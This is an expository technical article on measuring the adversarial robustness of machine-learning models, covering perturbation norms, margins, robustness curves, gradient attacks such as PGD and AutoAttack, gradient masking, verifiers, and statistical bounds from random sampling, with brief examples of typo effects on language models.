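# Estimating robustness within a perturbation ball, and what the estimate omits when only some perturbations are modelled

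## What is being estimated: balls, margins and thresholds

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep giving correct outputs when its input changes slightly, whether by attack or by accident. Such a change is called a *perturbation*. Most of the exact theory concerns changes to image pixels, but a perturbation can also be an edit to a language model's prompt, to a model's weights, or to a message passed between parts of a system. A robustness estimate gives the size of the perturbation a system can withstand before it fails.

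Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated the problem on GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. They raised or lowered every colour value in one picture by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, choosing whichever direction increased the network's error. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (example reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

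Language models have a similar weakness to small changes in text. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, gave an example using a word problem about the novels a writer called Regina produced this year and last. When "year" was mistyped as "yar" and "has" as "haas", a model reasoning step by step lost track of Regina's name, reversed the relation between the two years and gave a wrong answer. Typos also affect newer models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, mistyped one letter in a tenth of the words of each prompt, and GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 0.908 to 0.815. With extended reasoning switched on, its accuracy fell more, from 0.905 to 0.758.

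### Perturbation sets and balls

To say how large a change a system withstands, an evaluator has to decide which changes count and how to measure their size. A *perturbation family* is one kind of change, such as bounded pixel noise, rotation, character edits or paraphrase. The *threat model* specifies which families an adversary can use. A family is *modelled* if the evaluation explicitly includes it and unmodelled otherwise. The *perturbation set* of an input x contains every changed version of x that the evaluation allows.

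The most common perturbation set is a *ball*: every input within a distance ε of x,

B(x, ε) = { x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

The radius ε is the *budget*, and ‖δ‖ is a *norm*, a measure of the size of the change δ. For an input with d coordinates (the colour values of an image, say), three norms account for most of the literature:

- ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any one coordinate
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), the ordinary Euclidean length
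- ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|, the sum of all the changes

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of robustness proofs, illustrates the three balls in two dimensions, where the ℓ∞ ball is a square, the ℓ2 ball is a circle and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond. For an image, a small ℓ∞ ball allows every pixel value to change slightly but none to change drastically. An ℓ1 ball allows a few values to change drastically if the rest stay nearly fixed.

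Prompts have no equally natural geometry, so researchers count the changes made to the text. Gan and colleagues allow one, two, four or eight character edits, while Zhu and colleagues corrupt 5% to 30% of the words. Either count can serve as a budget. For both images and prompts, the evaluator assumes that the right answer stays the same throughout the set. This is easy to accept for a pixel change of 0.007 but needs checking for rewritten text.

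### Margin, robust accuracy and collapse threshold

The *margin* of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation in the modelled family that makes the system fail on it:

m(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : the system fails on x + δ }.

Papers define failure differently. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the model's own label, whether or not that label is correct. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), a failure is an output that differs from the true label, so an input that the model already gets wrong has a margin of zero. A classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit, and keeps doing so under every small change, therefore has a large margin under the first definition and a margin of zero under the second. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about proofs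 of robustness, which establish that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct.

*Robust accuracy* avoids this trap by counting only inputs that the system answers correctly under every perturbation within the budget. With the true-label margin, for n test inputs,

ρ(ε) = (number of test inputs with m(x) > ε) / n.

At ε = 0, ρ is ordinary accuracy. As ε grows, ρ can only stay level or fall. The plot of ρ against ε is the *robustness curve*. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) plots the error instead, so its curves rise where ρ falls.

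Much of the literature reports a single point on the curve. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) examined 22 publications and found that only five treated different budgets extensively. One point can be a poor basis for ranking models, because a model that leads at a small budget may trail at a larger one. Scionis and colleagues found that rankings often change with the budget. When they moved the budget away from the customary value on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, 17 defended models shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking.

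A *collapse threshold* reduces the curve to one number in the other direction. The evaluator fixes a level of performance α in advance and reports the budget at which the curve drops below it:

T(α) = the smallest ε at which ρ(ε) < α.

Authors have used different levels. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) reports the median distance, at which half the test inputs fail. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, when measuring with a rival method, took the budget at which 90% of inputs fail, and Scionis and colleagues use the point where robust accuracy reaches zero. All three numbers come from the same kind of curve, but a reader cannot compare them without knowing the level used for each.

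A threshold can be read in the same way from a curve of average performance under random changes, though it supports a weaker claim. Zhu and colleagues placed typos at random, and the average accuracy of their four main models fell from 0.74 on clean prompts to below 0.40 when typos affected 30% of the words. If the minimum acceptable accuracy is 0.40, the threshold for random typos is therefore below 30% of words, and it can only be lower for typos that an adversary picks.

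### A case in which the margin is exact

For most networks nobody can compute m(x) directly. A linear classifier is the exception. Suppose that a model computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, with one weight per input, and answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so to reach the boundary between the answers w·δ has to cancel f(x) entirely. Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of given size can achieve:

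|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with index q is the *dual* of the norm with index p. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Some perturbation always attains equality, so the smallest one that reaches the boundary has size

m_p(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

Actually changing the answer takes slightly more. Suppose the input is a 32 by 32 colour image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, every weight is +1 or −1, and the score is 24.

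| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3,072 | 24/3,072 ≈ 0.0078, about 2/255 |
| ℓ2 | √3,072 ≈ 55.4 | about 0.43 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 24 |

One model, on one image, has three margins. It would be a mistake to conclude that it is most robust in ℓ1, since the units differ. Shift every value by 0.0078 against the sign of its weight and the score drops to zero; that single altered image has size 0.0078 in ℓ∞, 0.43 in ℓ2 and 24 in ℓ1. But an ℓ1 budget of 24 also pays for something that looks nothing like it. Driving just 24 of the 3,072 values across their whole range, from black to full brightness or back, lowers the score by the same 24, and the ℓ∞ size of that change is 1, which is 128 times the ℓ∞ margin. (The formulas ignore the limits at 0 and 1. Values already at a limit cannot move further, so on a real image the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 margins may be somewhat larger.)

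Such tiny changes suffice because, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, their effects on the score add up across inputs, while the perturbation's ℓ∞ size does not grow with the number of inputs. Here, 3,072 changes of less than one per cent add up to 24. Goodfellow's team tested this on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% when each pixel could change by 0.25 in the worst direction.

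Göpfert and colleagues prove that a linear classifier's robustness curves in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ differ only in the scale of the budget axis. With a curved boundary, the choice of norm can also change the curve's shape. They place points around a parabola so that each lies at ℓ2 distance 1 from it. The ℓ2 error curve then jumps from zero to one at a single budget, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves climb in steps, because the same points lie at varying distances in those norms.

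### Bounds on the margin, and a rate that is not a margin

Where no formula exists, evaluators close in on the margin from two sides. An *attack* is a search procedure that looks for a perturbation causing failure. If it finds one of size 0.5, the margin is at most 0.5, and a better search might find a smaller one. A *certificate* is a proved lower bound: under the proof's stated assumptions, no perturbation below that size causes failure. So for every input

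certificate ≤ m(x) ≤ size of the smallest failure found,

and the true robust accuracy at any budget lies between the share of inputs with a sufficient certificate and the share that survive the attacks. Li and colleagues describe attack and proof as approaches to the same quantity by over-estimation and under-estimation.

The gap between the errors that attacks find and those that proofs can rule out can be very wide. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) evaluated models in an ℓ2 ball after they had been trained for provable robustness in ℓ∞. Attacks failed on many of the inputs, but the proofs could not rule out an error rate above 99%. Both results are correct, but they leave the models' robust accuracy in ℓ2 largely unknown.

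Random sampling estimates a *failure rate*, the share of perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution that cause failure. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, separates this from the worst-case questions (whether a failure exists in the ball, and how far away the nearest one is) and argues that the rate is often more useful where nobody is attacking. That seems right, but we can infer almost nothing about the margin from a low rate. In the linear example, suppose every value moves up or down by 3/255 at random. This budget exceeds the ℓ∞ margin, so the ball contains a failure. But random changes mostly cancel, and the score changes by only about 0.65 in a typical draw. A failure requires a change of 24, about 37 standard deviations, so no feasible number of samples would find one.

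The same gap exists in language models but is smaller. Gan and colleagues added typos to grade-school mathematics problems, choosing them either at random or by search. Random typos lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 43.7% to 39.2%. Four typos per question chosen by search lowered it to 27.1%.

### Two ways in which a reported margin misleads

An evaluator who misses a failure inside the ball can overestimate the margin. The random test at 3/255 is an extreme case of this error, which is harder to notice when it comes from a weak attack. Scionis and colleagues note that a high robust accuracy may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack, and that readers cannot tell which from the figure alone. More search can expose the error, and a valid certificate rules it out up to the proved radius.

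Neither remedy helps with failures outside the modelled families. The linear classifier is provably safe on this image at a budget of 1/255 in ℓ∞, and the margin of 2/255 is exact. Changing 24 values from one extreme to the other still flips the answer, which the proof does not rule out because that change is outside the ball. Real classifiers fail in the same way under changes that people would hardly call attacks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reproduces an image of a car that a then state-of-the-art network labelled "dog" after a rotation of at most 30 degrees and a shift of at most three pixels. Such a rotation alters many pixels by far more than 2/255, so even a perfect ℓ∞ result at that budget would not have ruled out this failure.

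With prompts, even the ranking of two models can depend on which family of perturbations the evaluator includes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how far accuracy fell under the most damaging perturbation of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding prompts with extra characters, such as spaces and quotation marks, lowered accuracy by 0.77 points for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 1.87 for Claude Opus 4.5, so GPT-5 looks more robust. Paraphrasing the prompts lowered accuracy by 5.66 points for GPT-5 and 0.38 for Claude Opus 4.5.

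## Estimating the margin by searching for failures

A formula gives the margin of a linear classifier, but for a deep network an evaluator has to search for failures. The ball contains too many images to try one by one, so most attacks choose a direction using the gradient of the *loss*, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The gradient has one entry for each colour value in the image, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.

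### Projected gradient descent, step by step

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) uses these signs to search an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image x.

1. Start at x, or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every colour value by a small step η in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back into the ball: if a value is now more than ε from where it started, reset it to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
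4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often hundreds of times, and record a failure if the label becomes wrong.
5. If no failure has turned up, restart from another random point.

Steps 2 and 3 together make one update:

x_{t+1} = Π[ x_t + η · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) ].

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label and Π is the projection. The method is called descent because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative. Suppose one colour value starts at 0.500, the budget is 0.03 and the step is 0.01. Three upward steps take the value to 0.530. A fourth would take it to 0.540, but the projection returns it to 0.530. In an ℓ2 ball, the projection instead scales the whole perturbation down to length ε, so a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others.

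Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient method takes a single step of size ε. Carlini, Katz and colleagues note in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) that it was designed to show how close to linear neural networks are, rather than to produce good adversarial examples. One step is enough for the linear classifier in the previous section, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere and the attack succeeds as soon as ε exceeds the exact margin. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image moves, so the search needs many small steps and its result can depend on the starting point.

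### From a budget to a margin

A PGD run at a fixed budget shows only whether it found a failure within that budget. To get a distance, an evaluator can bisect over budgets. If the attack fails at 2/255 and succeeds at 4/255, the next run uses 3/255, and each further run halves the interval. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations and added a search over the budget to every fixed-budget attack. With this search, two forms of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, were the best attacks in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. Repeated runs take time, though. In ℓ1 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, APGD with the budget search took about three times as long as a slightly weaker attack that searches for small perturbations directly.

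Bisection can give a false sense of precision. Its lower endpoint is only a budget at which one attack found no failure, though one may exist. The interval therefore converges to the smallest budget at which this attack succeeds, which may be well above the margin.

*Minimum-norm attacks* treat the size of the perturbation as the thing to minimise. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ),

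where g is positive while the network still gives the correct label and zero once it does not. With too small a weight c, the search stays close to x and never causes a failure. With too large a weight, it crosses the boundary but may stop farther out than necessary. The attacker therefore has to repeat the optimisation for several values of c, which Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Estimation Error*, identify as the main reason for its slow convergence. They also describe two faster designs. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) keeps a current radius, takes gradient steps, and projects the result onto the sphere of that radius. It shrinks the radius after a failure and enlarges it otherwise. DeepFool treats the network as linear at the current image, moves by the margin that the linear formula gives there,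 and repeats, usually about three times. It stops as soon as the label changes, and nothing guarantees that it has crossed the boundary at the nearest point.

However the search is done, the distance it returns is the size of a perturbation that causes a failure, so it is an upper bound on the margin. It equals the margin if the search ended at a nearest failure. A robustness curve drawn from these distances therefore lies on or above the true curve at every budget, usually by an unknown amount. Brau and colleagues found no earlier attack with a bound on its error, and the bound they derive for their own method holds only for inputs close enough to a sufficiently regular decision boundary.

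### Why a failed search is weak evidence

The simplest reason a search misses a nearby failure is that it stops too soon. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, attacked networks small enough for their exact margins to be computed. On networks that classify MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, PGD overestimated the margin by an average of 16% with fast settings and 11% with slower, more thorough ones. On CIFAR-10, the slower settings reduced the overestimate only from 20% to 19%.

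More steps cannot help once the search has settled in a local optimum, where every small move makes the result worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues examined such cases on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. The true nearest failure was often 30% or 40% closer than the best one found by an iterative attack, and the gradient had often pointed away from it at the start. When they first nudged the image towards the known solution, gradient descent found it. Random nudges did not help much, even though random restarts are the standard remedy for local optima. When the attack overestimated an image's distance to failure for one target label, it tended to do so for other labels as well.

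Ordinary software problems can have larger effects than either of these. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks on a scale where 100% means matching the best result from any attack they tried. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, the original implementation of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in one popular library scored about 26%. The library's version made five random starts instead of one, which made its estimate worse because it used up its allowed model evaluations before trying smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ2, the original code scored 36.2% and another library's version scored 95.9%; the two used different loss functions.

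Some of these faults show up when the evaluator removes the limit on perturbation size. The ball then contains images of every other class, so a working attack should succeed on every input. In the same tests, one implementation of the Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images in ℓ1 even with no limit. An attack that passes this check can find a failure for each input, but that failure may be much farther from the input than the nearest one.

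### Gradient masking and the defences that fell

A search can also fail because the gradient carries no useful information, which is called *gradient masking*. The linear classifier again gives an example. Suppose it outputs only the sign of its score, +1 or −1, and hides the score itself. Every image keeps its label, so the margin is still about 2/255. But the output is now flat everywhere except at the boundary, so PGD computes a zero gradient and never moves, even at a budget of 8/255, four times the margin. Random restarts do not help, because random changes mostly cancel and almost never reach the boundary. An evaluator who trusted the result would conclude that hiding the score had made the model robust, even though an attacker who worked out the score and followed its gradient would change the label in one step.

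Real defences have failed in much the same way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified masked gradients as a systematic weakness and broke seven of the defences accepted for ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Carlini and colleagues, more than half of that year's accepted defences were broken within months. The original evaluations had reported high robust accuracy because their attacks missed adversarial examples that existed.

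Croce and Hein responded in 2020 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the evaluator doesn't need to tune. Two are versions of APGD with different losses. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for a minimum-norm perturbation. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can get past some forms of gradient masking. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports that AutoAttack was run on more than 50 defended models and gave lower robust accuracy than first claimed in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

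AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. Talluri also describes a later attack that beat it on 16 of 20 defended models, and two cases of misleading gradients documented in 2025. One is TRADES, a widely used robust training method that masks gradients under some training settings. The other is diffusion purification, a defence that uses a generative model to clean each image before classification. Its apparent robustness collapsed once attackers correctly computed the gradients and sampled the defence's randomness.

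### The attack frontier and how close an attack comes to it

AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at one budget and doesn't measure how many failures it missed. Scionis and colleagues try to provide both the whole robustness curve and a measure of the shortfall. They start with seven minimum-norm solvers, each supporting some or all of the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms (ℓ0 counts how many values change). They run the solvers from several starting points and also aim them at particular wrong labels. For each image, they keep the smallest distance any run returned. The robustness curve drawn from these distances is the *attack frontier*.

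Their *Attack Optimality Index* (AOI) measures how close a single attack, or a combination of a few, comes to the frontier. Let ε_min be the budget at which the frontier reaches zero robust accuracy. Let A_a be the area under attack a's curve from 0 to ε_min, and A_* the area under the frontier. Then

AOI(a) = (ρ(0) · ε_min − A_a) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − A_*),

where ρ(0) is ordinary accuracy. An attack that matches the frontier scores 1, and one that finds nothing up to ε_min scores 0. The index comes from AttackBench, where Cinà and colleagues used it to rank single attacks.

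The area under a curve is the average distance the attack returned, with misclassified images counted as zero and distances above ε_min cut off there. Suppose that ordinary accuracy is 0.9, ε_min is 1, and the average distance is 0.30 on the frontier but 0.33 for the attack. The attack overestimates the distance by 10%, and its index is (0.9 − 0.33)/(0.9 − 0.30) = 0.95. But ε_min depends on the single most robust image in the test set. If one unusual image out of a thousand raised ε_min to 2, the two areas would barely change, and the same 10% overestimate would score (1.8 − 0.33)/(1.8 − 0.30) = 0.98. An index of 98% or 99% therefore doesn't by itself show that the overestimate is small.

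Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from it that need less. They measured computation in *queries*, meaning forward or backward passes through the model, and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack raised the average index most per query added. This produced three nested ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They chose the allocations using 17 defended models and tested the ensembles on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. The results below compare the ensembles with AutoAttack on those 13 models.

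| Norm | Mean AOI, from 4,000 to 12,000 queries | AOI at 12,000 equal to or above AutoAttack's | Robust accuracy equal to or below AutoAttack's at its usual budget | Mean difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83% to 98.94% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 98.83% to 99.56% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.29% to 99.57% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

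Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The last two columns also use the 12,000-query ensemble. In ℓ0, for which AutoAttack has no baseline, the index on the held-out models ranged from 98.1% to 99.8%.

In ℓ2, the ensembles improve on AutoAttack, sometimes by a large margin. On one ImageNet model, 20.3% of images survived AutoAttack, 16.8% survived the 4,000-query ensemble, and 15.5% survived the 12,000-query ensemble. Nearly a quarter of the images that survived AutoAttack were therefore not robust at that perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ results are closer. AutoAttack doesn't produce distances, so Scionis and colleagues interpolated its curve from ten perturbation budgets. Many of the ℓ∞ differences in the index are only one to three tenths of a point, small enough for interpolation error to matter. At the usual ℓ∞ budget, where no interpolation is needed, AutoAttack was slightly stronger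 on average and typically used fewer queries.

The case for measuring the whole curve is stronger than the case for using any one ensemble. The ℓ2 ranking shifts of at least five places mentioned earlier affect 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences, and all ten ImageNet models move at least two places in ℓ∞. For example, at the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, a model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations keeps 70.3% robust accuracy, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together keeps 58.9%. But the second model's curve falls more slowly, and the two cross at a larger budget. Scionis and colleagues also rank models by the area under the whole curve, as a share of the area for an imaginary defence that matches the best model in the set on each image. By this measure the second model is slightly ahead, at 60.4% against 59.5%. Which ranking to prefer depends on which budgets an attacker could plausibly use,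 and the area under the curve does not measure that.

### What agreement among attacks can show

The frontier is the best result in the pool, so it scores 100% by construction, however far it lies from the true margins. AutoAttack, which is not in the pool, directly indicates what the ensembles miss. On one ImageNet model in ℓ∞, 33.1% of images survived the 12,000-query ensemble and 32.2% survived AutoAttack. The test used 1,000 images, so AutoAttack must have found failures on at least nine where the ensemble found none within the budget, even though the ensemble's index for that model was 99.37%.

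The attacks in the pool are also too similar for their agreement to count as independent confirmation. All of them follow gradients, and many of their runs start from the same image, so one misleading gradient can lead several to the same poor solution. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. In a smaller check, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, used FAB to estimate margins and compared the share of images whose estimates exceeded 8/255 with AutoAttack's robust accuracy at that budget. The two differed by only 1.3 points on average for CIFAR-10 models. This is a sensible test for gross errors, but it is not independent confirmation either, because FAB is one of AutoAttack's four components.

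It also weakens a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues recommend. They advise rejecting a new defence if its curve at 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve at 12,000, since more queries can only lower the new defence's curve further. This is a reasonable way to save computation, but it does not prove that the new defence has smaller margins, because the established defence's true curve may lie well below its measured one. A proof would need a lower bound on the established defence's margins, which no attack can provide.

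### Attack distances against exact margins

The direct test is to compare attack distances with margins from a *complete verifier*, a program that, given enough time, finds the nearest failure and proves that nothing closer exists. Carlini and colleagues did this for the Carlini–Wagner attack, using ten MNIST images and all nine wrong labels for each. In the ℓ∞ cases that the verifier finished, the nearest failure was on average about 12% closer than the one the attack found. The attack was more accurate about the ratio between two networks' margins. On the 35 cases finished for both an ordinary network and one trained on adversarial examples, the average attack distance was 0.042 for the ordinary network and 0.18 for the other, while the exact averages were 0.039 and 0.165, an increase of a little over four times by either measure.

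In a much larger study, Marro and Lombardi trained 18 small networks, covering three architectures and three training methods on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and took about 2,300 test images from each dataset. For every image they recorded the smallest ℓ∞ distance found by a pool of seven attacks and then ran the complete verifier MIPVerify. The distance from the attacks overestimated the margin by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. For 98% of the CIFAR-10 images the error was less than 1/255.

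No single attack did as well. The lowest average overestimate from one attack was about 11% on MNIST and 6% on CIFAR-10, the latter from DeepFool. Uniform random noise, one of the seven attacks, needed about five times the true margin to cause a failure on MNIST and about thirteen times on CIFAR-10. The next table gives the average overestimate for each pool size. At each size, Marro and Lombardi chose the combination of attacks whose distances best tracked the exact ones.

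| Attacks in the pool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.98% | 6.11% |
| 2 | 7.99% | 4.71% |
| 3 | 4.71% | 2.54% |
| 4 | 4.36% | 2.21% |
| 5 | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| 7 | 4.09% | 2.21% |

The error stops shrinking before it reaches zero. An evaluator without the exact margins would see the estimate settle down and might well conclude that it had converged. (The last two attacks to join were random noise and the fast gradient method, both weak, so a stronger addition might have reduced the error further.)

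For all six architectures, the pool's overestimate was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. In the worst case, it rose from 4.5% to 8.8%. These errors are still modest, but adversarially trained models are the ones whose robustness people most want to measure.

A consistent overestimate can be corrected. Marro and Lombardi found that attack distance and exact margin are almost linearly related, so they fitted a lower line meant to have only 1% of exact margins below it. On images not used for the fit, the share below the line was close to 1% for nearly every network and about 4% in the worst case. The line gives an approximate, statistical lower bound on the margin, but fitting it requires exact margins for the same network.

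Those margins are infeasible to compute for networks of practical size. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a failure exists within a given ℓ∞ budget is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their largest network has about 80,000 parameters, and their best CIFAR-10 network is only 56% accurate. Even at this scale, they left out 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases because MIPVerify could not prove that it had found the nearest failure, and attacks may do worse on those. Errors of 2% to 4% are good evidence that strong pools work well on small networks that do not mask their gradients. We cannot infer from them the error on a large ImageNet model or on a defence that masks its gradients.

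## Estimating failure rates by random sampling

To estimate a failure rate by random sampling, an evaluator first chooses a probability distribution D over the ball, such as uniform noise. The rate is then the *failure probability*

p(x) = P( the system fails on x + δ ), with δ drawn from D.

Inputs with the same worst-case test result can differ widely in p. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) compares a point where the model is right on 99% of the surrounding region with one where it is right on only 1%. A worst-case test classifies both points as non-robust because it checks only whether the ball contains a failure.

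### From no failures to a bound

The *Monte Carlo* estimate of the failure rate p is k/n, where k is the number of failures among n randomly drawn perturbations. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which does not depend on the number of pixels, but rare failures require many draws. Estimating p to within about 10% takes roughly 100 observed failures, which means about 10,000 draws if one perturbation in a hundred causes failure and 100 million if one in a million does.

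Often no draw fails at all. An evaluator can still put an upper limit on p, because a long run of successes would be unlikely if failures were common. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is below about 3/n. For n = 700,000, the limit is about 4 in a million. Whether that is low enough depends on the use. At that rate, a camera that records 30 frames a second would produce a failure about every two hours if the noise in each frame were independent. The 95% confidence also applies to each image separately, so someone who tests 10,000 images this way should expect the limit to be wrong for some of them.

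Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, extend the same reasoning to samples that contain failures. They choose a tolerable failure probability τ and test the hypothesis that the true one is higher. If k of n draws fail, the p-value is

Σ C(n, i) τ^i (1 − τ)^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to k,

which is the chance of seeing at most k failures if p were exactly τ. The image passes if this falls below a chosen significance level. With k = 0 the sum reduces to (1 − τ)^n, and the 3/n limit follows. In their worked example, two of 30 draws fail and τ is 1%. The p-value is 0.9967, so the image does not pass. (They also claim that an older approximation, the Agresti–Coull interval, would have passed it. This reads the interval backwards: its lower end is 1.5%, which is evidence that the failure probability exceeds 1%.)

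Mu and Lim then turn the share of images that pass into a lower bound on *tower robustness*, the probability that a model correctly labels a random perturbation of a random input. If a share q passes at significance level a, the bound is (1 − τ)(q − a)/(1 + a). With their default of 0.1 for both τ and a, the bound cannot exceed 0.74 even if every image passes. Their best CIFAR-10 result, a bound of over 90.6% for noise within 8/255, must therefore use stricter settings. This seems an unnecessarily long way to estimate tower robustness alone, since one noisy copy of each of the 10,000 test images estimates it directly, with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The test on each image is more useful for finding fragile images and for covering those on which a formal proof has failed.

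### Why a low failure rate says little about the margin

Random changes of 3/255 almost never flip the answer of the linear classifier from the first section, although its ℓ∞ margin is only about 2/255. The same holds for much larger noise. If every value moves by 8/255, four times the margin, an attacker who chose all the directions would push the score from 24 to about −72. If independent fair coin flips set the directions instead, the answer changes only when at least 1,919 of the 3,072 values move in the harmful direction. On average 1,536 do, with a standard deviation of about 28, so a failure lies nearly 14 standard deviations from the mean. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent random terms strays far from its average, puts the failure probability below 10⁻⁴⁰.

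The next table repeats the calculation for larger noise, again ignoring the limits on pixel values at 0 and 1.

| Change to each value | Multiple of the margin | Share of values that must move harmfully | Failure probability | Expected failures in 700,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 4 | 62.5% | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | effectively none |
| 16/255 | 8 | 56.3% | about 2 × 10⁻¹² | about 0.000002 |
| 24/255 | 12 | 54.2% | about 2 × 10⁻⁶ | about 1.5 |
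| 0.14 | 18 | 52.8% | about 10⁻³ | about 700 |

The noise must reach 0.14, about 18 times the margin, before one sample in 1,000 fails. If 700,000 draws produce no failures, an evaluator who knows that the classifier is linear can conclude only that the margin is more than about a twelfth of the noise size. For a network of unknown shape, the draws imply no lower bound on the margin.

The failures in this example lie in a wide cone around the worst direction. A perturbation four times as long as the margin changes the answer if it points within about 75 degrees of that direction. But in 3,072 dimensions, almost every random direction is within a few degrees of perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so random draws hardly ever land in the cone.

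Han and colleagues derive the general rule for linear models. With two classes and normally distributed noise, the failure probability is

p = Φ(−m₂/σ),

where m₂ is the ℓ2 margin, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each single value, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They show that the formula also holds approximately for many other kinds of independent noise when there are many inputs. The whole noise vector has length about σ√d, but only about σ of it points towards the boundary. For one draw in 1,000 to fail, the noise must therefore be about √d/3 times as long as the margin. That factor is 18 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 125 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values.

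### Random noise against attacks on real networks

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a similar result for noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius r. If the boundary near the image is flat and lies at distance m, the failure probability is at most

½ (1 − m²/r²)^(d/2),

which shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs d grows.

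They then tested real networks. For each image on which a gradient attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls up to ten times the size of the attack's perturbation, and counted the image as failing if any draw changed its label. On CIFAR-10, which they split into pairs of classes, the attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. Of those images, 0.17% failed under noise from a ball of twice the attack's size, 2.6% at five times and 41% at ten times. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 94% of images for one standard network and 97% for another, but noise at ten times the attack's size caused failures on only 2.5% and 1.4% of those images. Training on noisy CIFAR-10 images did little to reduce the networks' susceptibility to attack and lowered their accuracy considerably.

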